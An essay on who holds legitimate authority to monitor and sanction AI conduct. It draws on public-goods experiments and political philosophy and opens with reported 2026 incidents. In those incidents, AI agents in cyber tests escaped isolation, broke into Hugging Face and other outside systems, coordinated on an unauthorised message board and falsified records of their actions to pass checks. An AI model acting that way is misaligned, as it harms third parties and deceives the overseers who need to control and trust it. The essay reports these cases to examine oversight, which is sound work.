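# Authority to monitor and sanction AI conduct: legitimacy and the concentration of power

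## What monitoring and sanctioning AI conduct involves

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are effective only if someone can detect and penalise breaches. Enforcement authority is the recognised right to monitor conduct, find that someone has broken a rule and impose a sanction. Monitoring means gathering information on what an AI system or its operator does, from reports, tests, logs, inspections or records of the chips involved. The operator is the person, company or state that develops, deploys or runs the system. A sanction is a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a recall, a blocked release, a shutdown or, between states, the use of force.

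Legislatures, presidents, companies and private testing bodies all hold or claim some of this authority. How they divide it affects the distribution of power as well as safety. An enforcer that can read a company's records and stop its models has power over that company and everyone who relies on it, and officials could use that power for purposes that no rule covers. But if enforcement is too weak to check the companies or states that own the strongest AI, those owners keep whatever power it gives them.

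### The incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Both test how well their models can break into computer systems, and at both companies these tests ended up reaching real systems. The AI systems being tested were agents, meaning they take actions over many steps with little human direction.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the larger case. In July, agents that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from one another got round both barriers. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to pass their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the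 attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in total. The earliest cases dated from April. The models reached the internet through a connection left open by a misconfiguration, without forcing their way out, although Anthropic had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems.

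### The five steps of enforcement

Making and enforcing a rule takes five steps: writing the rule, observing conduct, finding a breach, imposing a sanction and hearing an appeal. One body can carry out all five, or a different body can carry out each.

Several bodies had made rules relevant to the July attack. OpenAI had set limits on its own tests. California had passed SB 53, a law for frontier developers, in 2025, and also had much older, more general law on unfair competition and public nuisance. Whoever makes a rule influences the later steps through its definitions. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, so the definition of that term affects what officials learn. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the term includes loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

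It was companies that observed the agents' conduct, and they did so late. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

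Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was behind it. Accounts of the next few days conflict. OpenAI writes that an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July led its staff to discover the connection to the attack a day later, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In Anthropic's case, the first two organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed the breach.

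Public bodies got involved afterwards, mostly by requesting information. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*), and a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further, subpoenaing OpenAI in September and suing it on 16 November. His complaint alleges that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Only 27 of those episodes were public when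 he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and the episodes were not necessarily successful attacks. But if the numbers are right, outsiders knew of only about a third of the episodes that OpenAI knew about.

Reporting laws narrow that gap more for officials than for the public. CalMatters (2025) explains that incident reports under SB 53 go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets blacked out, and that citizens cannot obtain them through records requests. Summary reports start in 2027.

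Finding a breach requires an account of the facts and a decision that they broke a rule. The outside researchers who investigated an incident at OpenAI supplied only the first. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests a developer's models or inspects its practices), and the third works for Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days on the premises and took no fee, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and their remit excluded its response to the incident. The researchers, Wijk and colleagues, stand by their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgment calls while drafting were affected by the thought that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, a problem for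 anyone who investigates by invitation. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

Anthropic assessed the breaches by its own models and concluded that they were closer to a failure of the test set-up than to a fault in the models' aims. That may well be right, but it also reflects better on the company's product, and one of the three models kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. When Anthropic published this conclusion, a review by METR was still only under discussion.

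The companies imposed the first sanctions, if they can be called that, on themselves. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved (the learned numbers that make it up) and paused part of its training programme. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. These measures cost money and delayed work, but each company could decide when to resume. California is asking for sanctions that OpenAI could not lift by itself: a court order to change its practices, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 episodes as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. The court order probably matters more, since a strict one could come close to blocking power, the authority to stop the training, release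 or use of a model.

Appeals have hardly arisen yet, because no court has ruled. OpenAI can contest the suit, and the losing side can go to a higher court. Sanctions by private companies often have no appeal stage, as Hugging Face found during its own investigation. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face sent the providers feedback, but its real remedy was to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines.

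In that small episode, the providers wrote the rule, screened the requests, classed them as attacks and refused them. A body that controls so many steps can act without anyone's cooperation, and others can't easily correct its mistakes. SB 53 divides the steps among several bodies. The legislature wrote the rule, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces civil penalties, as Brookings describes. The number of steps a body controls is only a rough measure of its power, though, because an enforcer that gets all its evidence from the company it is investigating depends on that company, whatever its formal powers.

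### Operators and AI systems as targets

A sanction can fall on the operator or on the AI system. Courts can fine an operator, and victims can sue it. A system has no money to lose, but its operator can stop it, retrain it or cut off its access.

Bonta has sued the operator, OpenAI. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses talk of rogue machines and blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that another lawsuit, from September, claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents"; OpenAI calls that suit meritless. Criminal law may fit less well, because many offences require intent. Hugging Face's chief executive said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's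 part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An operator can also be sued over what its users do. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person behind a mass school shooting.

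Stopping or retraining a system works differently from punishment, though it can look similar. The threat of a fine deters people because they foresee it, remember earlier fines and have something to lose. The July agents were many copies of a handful of models, and stopping one copy left the rest at work. Retraining changes a model's behaviour directly, without giving it a reason to behave, and can make that behaviour worse. OpenAI found that one training run behind the main model had reinforced elaborate cheating. Agents that expect to be checked may also conceal what they did. The July agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to examine how they had reached their answers, and they looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Measures against a system are therefore more like recalling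 and repairing a product than sentencing an offender, and someone has to be held responsible for the harm separately.

They also need a person with the authority to stop a run. After July, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, the company detected another agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, and the run continued for two more hours. If that is accurate, the new rules had not yet led to a quick stop.

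### Power, authority, legitimacy and acceptance

Power is the ability to bring something about, with or without permission. The agents that gained administrator access to Hugging Face's servers had power over them but no right to it. Authority is a right that law or another recognised rule confers. Bonta had the authority to demand OpenAI's records, but if his complaint is accurate, that authority gave him little power, since most of what he received was already public.

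Legitimacy is the right to rule or enforce, and a legal title does not guarantee it. An official who pursued one company for reasons that have no basis in the law would keep his office but lose some of his claim to obedience. OpenAI hints at such a complaint when it objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic. Neither point settles whether the lawsuit is legitimate, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes authority legitimate.

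An authority is accepted when people believe it is legitimate, whether or not it is. Bonta's office has been building up its own AI oversight programme, while industry and some Republican lawmakers want California to defer to federal authorities, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Whether these groups accept the state's authority does not show whether the state has the right to enforce, but their opposition does make that authority harder to use.

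### Kinds of enforcer

The same conduct can bring in several enforcers at once. Stanciuc reports from the California case that OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites. This gives a foreign state an interest in how an American company runs its tests.

| Enforcer | Source of its authority | Steps it typically holds | Typical sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature-made regulator, such as the EU's AI regulators | Statute | Observing, finding a breach, sanctioning | Fines, recalls, blocked releases |
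| Executive, such as a US federal task force | Public office, orders, negotiated deals | Observing and sanctioning, sometimes rule-making | Lawsuits, lost government contracts |
| Industry body | Agreement among member companies | Rule-making, observing, finding a breach | Loss of membership or certification |
| Company | Ownership and contract | Often all five, over its own systems and users | Refused requests, closed accounts, shutdown, retraining |
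| Foreign state | Its own law and treaties, or power alone | Observing and sanctioning | Trade limits, chip export controls, force |

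## Why a group would create a shared enforcer

Companies and states may dislike oversight and still want someone to enforce a rule on all of them. Each can gain if everyone follows the rule but lose if it follows the rule alone. Economists study this kind of collective-action problem with the public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot.

### The public goods game

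Each of n players starts with e tokens, puts c_i of them into the pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Player i therefore receives:

payoff = e − c_i + (m/n) × (sum of all contributions)

In a game with four players, each has 20 tokens, and contributions to a shared pot are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If all of them contribute everything, the pot of 80 grows to 128 and each gets 32. If one player contributes nothing, the pot of 60 grows to 96 and each gets 24, but the free rider also keeps the original 20 and ends up with 44. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. Each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The same dilemma arises whenever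 the multiplier m is above 1 but below the number of players n.

If players can punish one another, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, then cancelling the free rider's gain of 12 tokens (44 instead of 32) costs 4. A contributor who pays the whole 4 ends the round with 20, no better off than if nobody had contributed, while the other two contributors keep their 24. Punishing may still be worthwhile, because if the free rider reforms, everyone earns 32 in the next round. But the others will earn that 32 without having paid for the punishment, so each would rather leave it to someone else. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It is worst in the last round, when punishing cannot bring any later gain. Players who care only about money will not punish then, and if everyone foresees this, the threat of punishment stops working in the round before,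 and so on back to the first round.

With a shared enforcer, nobody has to wait for a volunteer. If each player paid 1 token a round into a fund, the fund could cover the 4 tokens of punishment. As long as the threat worked, each player would earn 31 tokens instead of 20, even if the enforcer kept the unspent money. But players pay for the enforcer in every round, even when nobody cheats.

For competing AI developers, a contribution is safety effort, such as testing a model thoroughly, sealing off the test environment or delaying a release. The developer pays for this effort, but others share the benefit. When OpenAI failed to seal off its tests in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A developer that skimps on safety can release sooner and still profit from any public trust its rivals' care has earned. It could therefore sincerely want strict rules for everyone, yet cut corners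 while there are none. This argument assumes that carelessness harms other developers. If accidents hurt only the careless company, it would already have enough reason to take care. If they hurt only the public, developers would have little reason of their own to want an enforcer.

### Hobbes, Locke and Ostrom on who may punish

A group that agrees on the need for punishment still has to decide who should do it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that promises bind nobody unless some power can make people keep them. He concluded that people should give up their right to govern themselves to a single sovereign, on condition that everyone else does the same. That would settle who does the punishing, but it leaves nobody to punish the sovereign.

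John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that without a government everyone may punish those who break the law of nature. He thought people are biased in their own favour, so they excuse themselves and punish others too harshly, which gives them a reason to set up a common judge. The same bias gave him a reason to oppose absolute monarchy, since an absolute ruler would judge every complaint about his own conduct. His concern also applies to AI developers, since a company that could stop a rival's release might win the rival's customers by finding it guilty.

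In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without handing them to the state or to private owners. In the ones that lasted, the users monitored one another or appointed monitors who answered to them. Sanctions were small for a first offence and heavier for later ones. Monitoring often took little extra effort, because farmers waiting for their turn at the water were already watching their neighbours. AI developers have the expertise to inspect one another, but they don't see each other's work in the course of doing their own. Starting with a mild sanction also makes sense only if the group can survive the first offence.

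### Experiments on mutual punishment

By the reasoning above, players who care only about money should never punish. Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this on 112 students in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, with the same groups of four, 20 tokens and return of 0.4 per token as in the example. Everyone played ten anonymous rounds with the option to punish and ten without. Some students stayed in one group, while others got new partners each round. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points against the same person cost 30.

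| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave everything when others could punish them, and 53% gave nothing when others could not. Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest. In fixed groups, someone who fell 14 or more tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders, which made contributors willing to pay to punish them.

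Players in fixed groups might still have hoped to benefit later from a reformed free rider. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) removed that motive in a further experiment by ensuring that no two players met twice. Cooperation still flourished with punishment and broke down without it. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) found a willingness to punish in all 15 populations studied, not only among students in rich countries, although its strength varied a great deal.

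However, people sometimes punish the wrong person. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with groups in 16 places around the world. In some places, players punished generous contributors about as much as free riders, and in a few this cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Such antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Revenge probably explains part of it, which is close to what Locke feared. A free rider who has lost tokens may retaliate against the people they suspect of punishing them.

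None of these players chose the system they played under, but Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people, in groups of 12, decide in each of 30 rounds whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. Members of the sanctioning community could spend a token to give someone one token or take away three. In the first round 36.9% of players joined it, and in the last round 92.9% did. Its members earned less than outsiders before round 5 (36.7 tokens a round against 42.6) but later earned more (47.1 against 41.4).

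Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The result met all their criteria in five laboratories. In Oxford only 63.9% chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. The initial reluctance to join did not recur, as at least half of the players in every laboratory chose sanctions from the start. So people with a free choice often come to prefer a group that can punish them, at least in Europe and when the stakes are small.

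### Experiments on a single enforcer

Mutual punishment works less well when it is expensive. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, set up such a case with 350 students in groups of five. Each token a member spent on punishment took only one token from the target, and a complete free rider gained 14. Since nobody could spend more than 10 tokens on punishing another member, no single member could cancel that gain. In one version of the game, members could transfer their punishment power to others. A member who received all of one other member's power took away two tokens for each one spent, and could therefore cancel the gain by spending 7.

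Over 20 rounds, cooperation declined in the groups that could not transfer power and rose slightly, on average, in those that could. It also declined in a third set of groups, which had transfers imposed on them that were copied from the groups that had chosen freely. The same concentration of power thus worked only when members had chosen who would hold it, and even then in just 17 of 27 groups. The other 10 gave up similar amounts of power for most of the game but scattered it, or gave it to people who did not reliably punish free riders.

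Hobbes might have approved of the successful groups, but their enforcers were unusually harmless. Power in this game brought no income, and the most powerful members earned the least because they spent their own money on punishing others. Members could also take back the power they had given away each round. A sovereign who could draw an income from power and refuse to return it would be a much greater risk.

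Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let players choose between punishing one another and funding a common punisher, comparable to a police force. When the common punisher also punished cooperators who refused to fund it, most players chose it, although it cost money even when there was nobody to punish. An AI enforcer that relied on voluntary fees would probably need a similar way to penalize developers that behaved well but did not pay.

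How the enforcer is chosen also matters. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a meta-analysis found punishment by peers more effective than punishment by a central authority, but punishment by an authority the group had elected was more effective than either. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) tested election directly among Ugandan farmers. One monitor in each group, chosen by vote or by lottery, held all the power to punish, and the farmers cooperated more under elected monitors. A companion article covering 1,541 farmers from 50 communities, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012), likewise reports that the size of a central authority's effect depends on the political process behind it. These experiments measure whether people accept an authority, which is not the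 same as whether it is legitimate.

Elections can also produce an enforcer that serves only its supporters. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect someone to set everyone's contributions. The groups generally chose public-spirited leaders, replaced those who did not deliver and reached full contributions. But in some cases a bare majority used the leader to exploit the other players.

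Consent to an enforcer is hardest to get from the people who most need one. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted players into cooperative and uncooperative groups, then gave both an institution with several of the features Ostrom had identified, including monitoring, rewards and punishments. Even the uncooperative groups contributed a great deal when the experimenters fixed the rules and set high punishments, but they failed to build a working institution when they could vote on the rules. Similarly, AI developers that already want to be careful might elect a good enforcer, while the others might have to have one forced on them. Judging by the Ugandan results, an enforcer they did not choose will probably find it harder to win their cooperation.

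A single enforcer also needs reliable information. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports an experiment in which information about contributions contained errors. Giving only one player the power to punish ended the punishment of cooperators but did not raise cooperation.

The enforcer may also be corrupt. When Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017) let players bribe the leader who held the power to punish, contributions fell by about a quarter. Stronger punishment powers normally raise contributions, but when bribery was possible they lowered them, presumably because a leader who can punish more severely can sell protection from punishment.

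An enforcer that openly profits from punishing may do little to promote cooperation. The review article *Punishment: one tool, many uses* describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishments promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, rather than earning more by punishing. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid to punish, the people they punished later contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that payment obscures the message of a punishment because the target can attribute it to greed. The groups did not notice this effect and kept rewarding severe punishers at their own expense. However, Ostrom documented communities where monitors kept part of the fines, and some of those arrangements lasted. A share of the fines gives a monitor a reason to look for violations. The laboratory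 evidence favours a fixed income but offers less guidance on how to keep a monitor with a fixed income alert.

### AI agents as players

AI agents may come to police one another, now that operators run hundreds of them at once. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Gürerk game for groups of seven language-model agents. In each of 15 rounds, the agents chose a community with or without sanctions and decided how much to contribute. Those in the sanctioning community could also reward or punish its other members.

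Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens and nearly always chose the sanctioning community. Those running on o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before answering), contributed 5.4 and mostly stayed out. All the models preferred rewards, averaging between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 for the human players in the original experiment. The model that punished most, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. But that figure comes from a single run, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so it would be rash to assume that reasoning still makes agents selfish.

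*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used the four-player design of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter with models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which are also well behind today's best. Without punishment, human contributions fall from round to round. The agents' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop even when Teo told them it was the last round. Adding a punishment stage did not increase cooperation. Teo infers that the agents recognise the kind of game and play a fixed level of strategy, rather than working out what to do from the rounds they have just played. If so, fines among such agents would do little, and their high contributions would not be a result of enforcement. Neither experiment tested agents with real tasks to complete, and the July agents, which went to great lengths to pass a test, behaved very differently from players handing out rewards.

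### From the laboratory to AI developers

The basic dilemma can arise among any players, not only students, when one party gives something up and the benefit spreads to others. But there are few frontier developers, and fewer states that host them, and they differ widely in strength. With fewer players, each gets back more of what it contributes. At a multiplier of 1.6, two players would each recover 0.8 of a token contributed, twice as much as in a group of four. If the benefits are unequal, a player that receives more than 62.5% of the total comes out ahead by contributing even if nobody else does, since 0.625 × 1.6 = 1. A dominant developer or state might therefore pay for both safety and enforcement out of self-interest.

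Laboratory groups seem to rely on their strongest member to punish. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found that players left punishment to whoever could do it most cheaply, without discussing it, even when that person lost money by it. This settles who will punish, but outside the laboratory the strongest member may also be the most likely to abuse the role. Two rivals are in an even worse position. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) studied a two-player game between strong and weak partners. They found that punishment added nothing to what players achieved by cooperating first, and sometimes provoked retaliation. Two competing states are more like that pair than like a group of four students.

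Most of the games also let everyone see exactly what each player had contributed, whereas outsiders can see little of a developer's safety effort. An enforcer that misses some breaches must impose larger penalties for those it catches. In the worked example, the free rider gains 12 tokens, so an enforcer that catches one breach in three must take at least 36 tokens per caught breach to cancel the expected gain. California's complaint implies that only about a third of OpenAI's losses of control were public when the state sued, so one in three is not an unreasonably low rate to assume. If the enforcer caught only one in four, the penalty would have to be 48 tokens, more than the 44 the free rider has. Fines alone could not then deter free riding, and the enforcer would need better monitoring or another kind of sanction, such as blocking a release.

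Higher stakes change the problem in other ways. Players in Gross and colleagues' Maastricht experiment earned about €21 each and lost only cents in a bad round, so they could learn from mistakes, as the members of Gürerk's sanctioning community did during their unprofitable first rounds. A severe AI accident might leave no chance to learn. The games also add contributions together, so three careful players partly make up for a careless one. With AI, one developer's failure could do enormous damage however careful the others had been, so an enforcer would have to concentrate on the worst performer rather than the average level of safety.

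It is also unclear whether companies would punish as people do. Anger drove much of the punishment in the experiments, but a company's managers have to justify spending money out of anger. Companies may act more like the purely self-interested player in the theory, who leaves punishment to others. If so, developers would need a standing enforcer more than the students did, but would also be less willing to pay for one.

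The players who moved to the sanctioning community did so partly because only its members shared the pot. The benefits of AI safety rarely go only to those who join an agreement. A developer that stays outside still benefits if the members prevent a disaster, and it may win business from them while they bear the cost of prevention. Careful developers could create an enforcer for themselves, but it would not cover the developers that most needed watching unless it could also compel companies or states that had never agreed to it.

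## When authority to enforce is legitimate

An enforcer needs some right to compel companies and states that never agreed to its authority. According to *Public Conception of Political Authority*, the most prominent accounts base that right on reason, consent or a fair procedure.

Suppose a few hundred former employees of the leading AI laboratories form a body called the Panel, which can block the training, release or use of any model in the world. Its members are honest, and better than anyone else at judging which models are dangerous. No legislature or treaty created the Panel, and its members choose their own successors. Its orders take effect because data centres cut off anyone who defies them.

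Calling the Panel legitimate could mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in enforcing orders, having the power to impose moral duties, and having a full right to rule, which adds a claim to the subjects' obedience. The Panel might be justified in stopping a dangerous release even if the developer had no duty to obey it, just as a bystander may take a knife from an attacker without having authority over him.

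### Consent

A. John Simmons and Leslie Green defend the strictest view, that nobody may impose duties on other people without their agreement. Agreement works much like a promise, so if every developer signed a contract accepting the Panel's rulings, each would owe the Panel obedience within the contract's terms. Locke thought that even real consent cannot authorise a ruler to enslave or deliberately impoverish the people who gave it.

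Developers' signatures would not cover their users or anyone else the Panel affects. A defender might say that these people consent tacitly by continuing to build or use AI. Simmons allows tacit consent only if people understand what counts as consenting, know how and when to do it, can do it easily, and can refuse without suffering too much harm. A developer that refused the Panel would have to leave the industry, because the Panel's authority reaches every country. David Hume made a similar complaint about governments, arguing that citizens do not consent merely by staying in their country, just as someone carried onto a ship does not accept the captain's authority merely by declining to jump into a stormy sea. Defenders of tacit consent reply that people do bind themselves under pressure, as soldiers do when they surrender, but those soldiers make a promise, which a developer does not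 do merely by continuing to work.

Lea Brilmayer argues that whoever asks for tacit consent needs some standing to ask. If a window washer enters a boardroom and proposes a motion, the directors' silence does not pass it. One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that anyone may propose an authority where none exists yet, provided people can object without fear. Worldwide AI enforcement may be such a case, but developers could hardly object without fear to a body that can already cut them off.

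Hardly any government passes the test of consent. Simmons accepts that conclusion, which philosophers call philosophical anarchism. Failing the test therefore does not distinguish the Panel from an ordinary food inspectorate. The test also lets a reckless developer exempt itself by refusing to sign, so many philosophers look for a source of authority that does not depend on everyone's agreement.

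### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz bases authority on the help it gives to the people who obey. On his account, one party has authority over a person if that person would act more in line with the reasons they already have by following the party's orders than by deciding alone. The orders must be based on those reasons, and they replace the person's own weighing of them instead of adding one more reason to weigh. Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as the choice of friends.

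A developer already has reason not to release a model that would help someone build a biological weapon, but the prospect of beating a rival to market may distort its judgment. If it would make fewer mistakes by following the Panel, it has a duty to do so, and it may not reopen every ruling it dislikes. Raz would allow it to disobey only when the Panel was clearly mistaken. He also thought political authorities get much of their legitimacy from securing coordination, which supports the Panel's authority because it could solve the developers' collective-action problem.

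This kind of authority can extend to some developers and some questions but not others. The Panel would have it over a careless developer but not over one whose own safety staff judged its models better than the Panel did. The Panel might have authority on weapons risks but not on what a chatbot should tell people about religion. A power to block any model for any reason goes well beyond what the Panel's skill could justify.

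Developers also need some way to tell whether obeying helps them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that Raz's account relies on subjects being able to assess an authority's record. The Panel's record would be lopsided, because a dangerous model it let through might do visible harm, but a harmless model it blocked would never run, so nobody could show that the block was a mistake.

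Other philosophers doubt that being helpful is enough to give someone authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the advice but does not have to answer to the adviser for it. Thomas Christiano adapts a story about an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he will run it badly. Following their orders slows weapons production, so on Raz's account they seem to have authority over him, which is hard to believe. Raz replied that a power to create duties is different from a right to rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, which revisits his account, he admits that it may appear too thin. The Panel's skill would give developers a strong reason to listen to it, but these examples make it doubtful that developers would be answerable to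 it.

### Democratic authority

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a right to rule comes from the way people make decisions. Because citizens disagree about justice, a society shows that it treats them as equals by giving each of them an equal say, liberal rights and an economic minimum, rather than by adopting one group's idea of justice. He calls this principle public equality. Someone who defies a democratic decision claims a larger say than everyone else, so the duty to obey does not depend on whether the decision was good. The duty lapses, however, if a legislature knowingly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. Christiano thinks majority support would give no authority to a law that, for example, barred one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two.

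Nobody elected the Panel, so it has no democratic authority of its own, though a legislature could lend it some. Christiano thinks a court may overturn laws if it reliably strikes down those that violate public equality and leaves the rest alone. By the same reasoning, the Panel would have to reliably stop dangerous models and let safe ones through.

It is harder to say which legislature could give an enforcement body authority over the whole world. Christiano holds that equal votes are appropriate when people have roughly equal stakes in a decision. The clearest case is what he calls a common world, where nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with everyone else's. Many countries fit that description, but it is less clear that humanity as a whole does. If a model could kill people everywhere, their stakes in blocking it might be close to equal, but people worldwide have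 very unequal stakes in whether one country's schools may use a particular tutoring program. On this view, a worldwide mandate would be easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for anything else.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, wrote for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They reject the idea that the consent of states is enough, because a tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on, and even a weak democracy may be unable to afford to stay out. They also think it unrealistic to require a worldwide democracy, since there is no worldwide public that debates common problems. Their own standard has several parts:

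- **Democratic consent:** democracies that respect rights should give their continuing consent. An institution without it is presumably illegitimate, though there can be exceptions.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** no feasible alternative should offer significantly greater benefits without excessive costs of switching.
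- **Integrity:** there must be no pattern of gross disparity between what the institution does and its own stated procedures and goals.
- **Openness to challenge:** the institution must give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them contest both the standards it answers to and the people it answers to.

Moral acceptability, benefit and integrity are matters of degree, and the more of each an institution has, the stronger its claim.

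The Panel has no democratic consent. It might offer a great benefit if no better-governed body could do the same job. Its integrity would depend on how it treated its members' former employers. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A Panel that relaxed its standards for models from its members' old laboratories would fail in the same way.

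Openness would be the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because evidence that a model can help build a weapon may also help someone build one. Buchanan and Keohane ask for a strong presumption of transparency, which allows some secrets, but they would presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withheld what outsiders need to judge it. The Panel would therefore need outsiders whom the public trusted and who could see the secret evidence. Even that might not be enough, because Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that mostly lack coercive power, and a body that can shut down a company's main product should presumably meet a stricter standard.

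### Lazar's three questions

In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used and who holds it. He applies these questions to all power, but most strictly to power that governs. A good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. Even if the Panel aimed only to prevent disasters and followed fair procedures, people could still object that its members had no right to the job.

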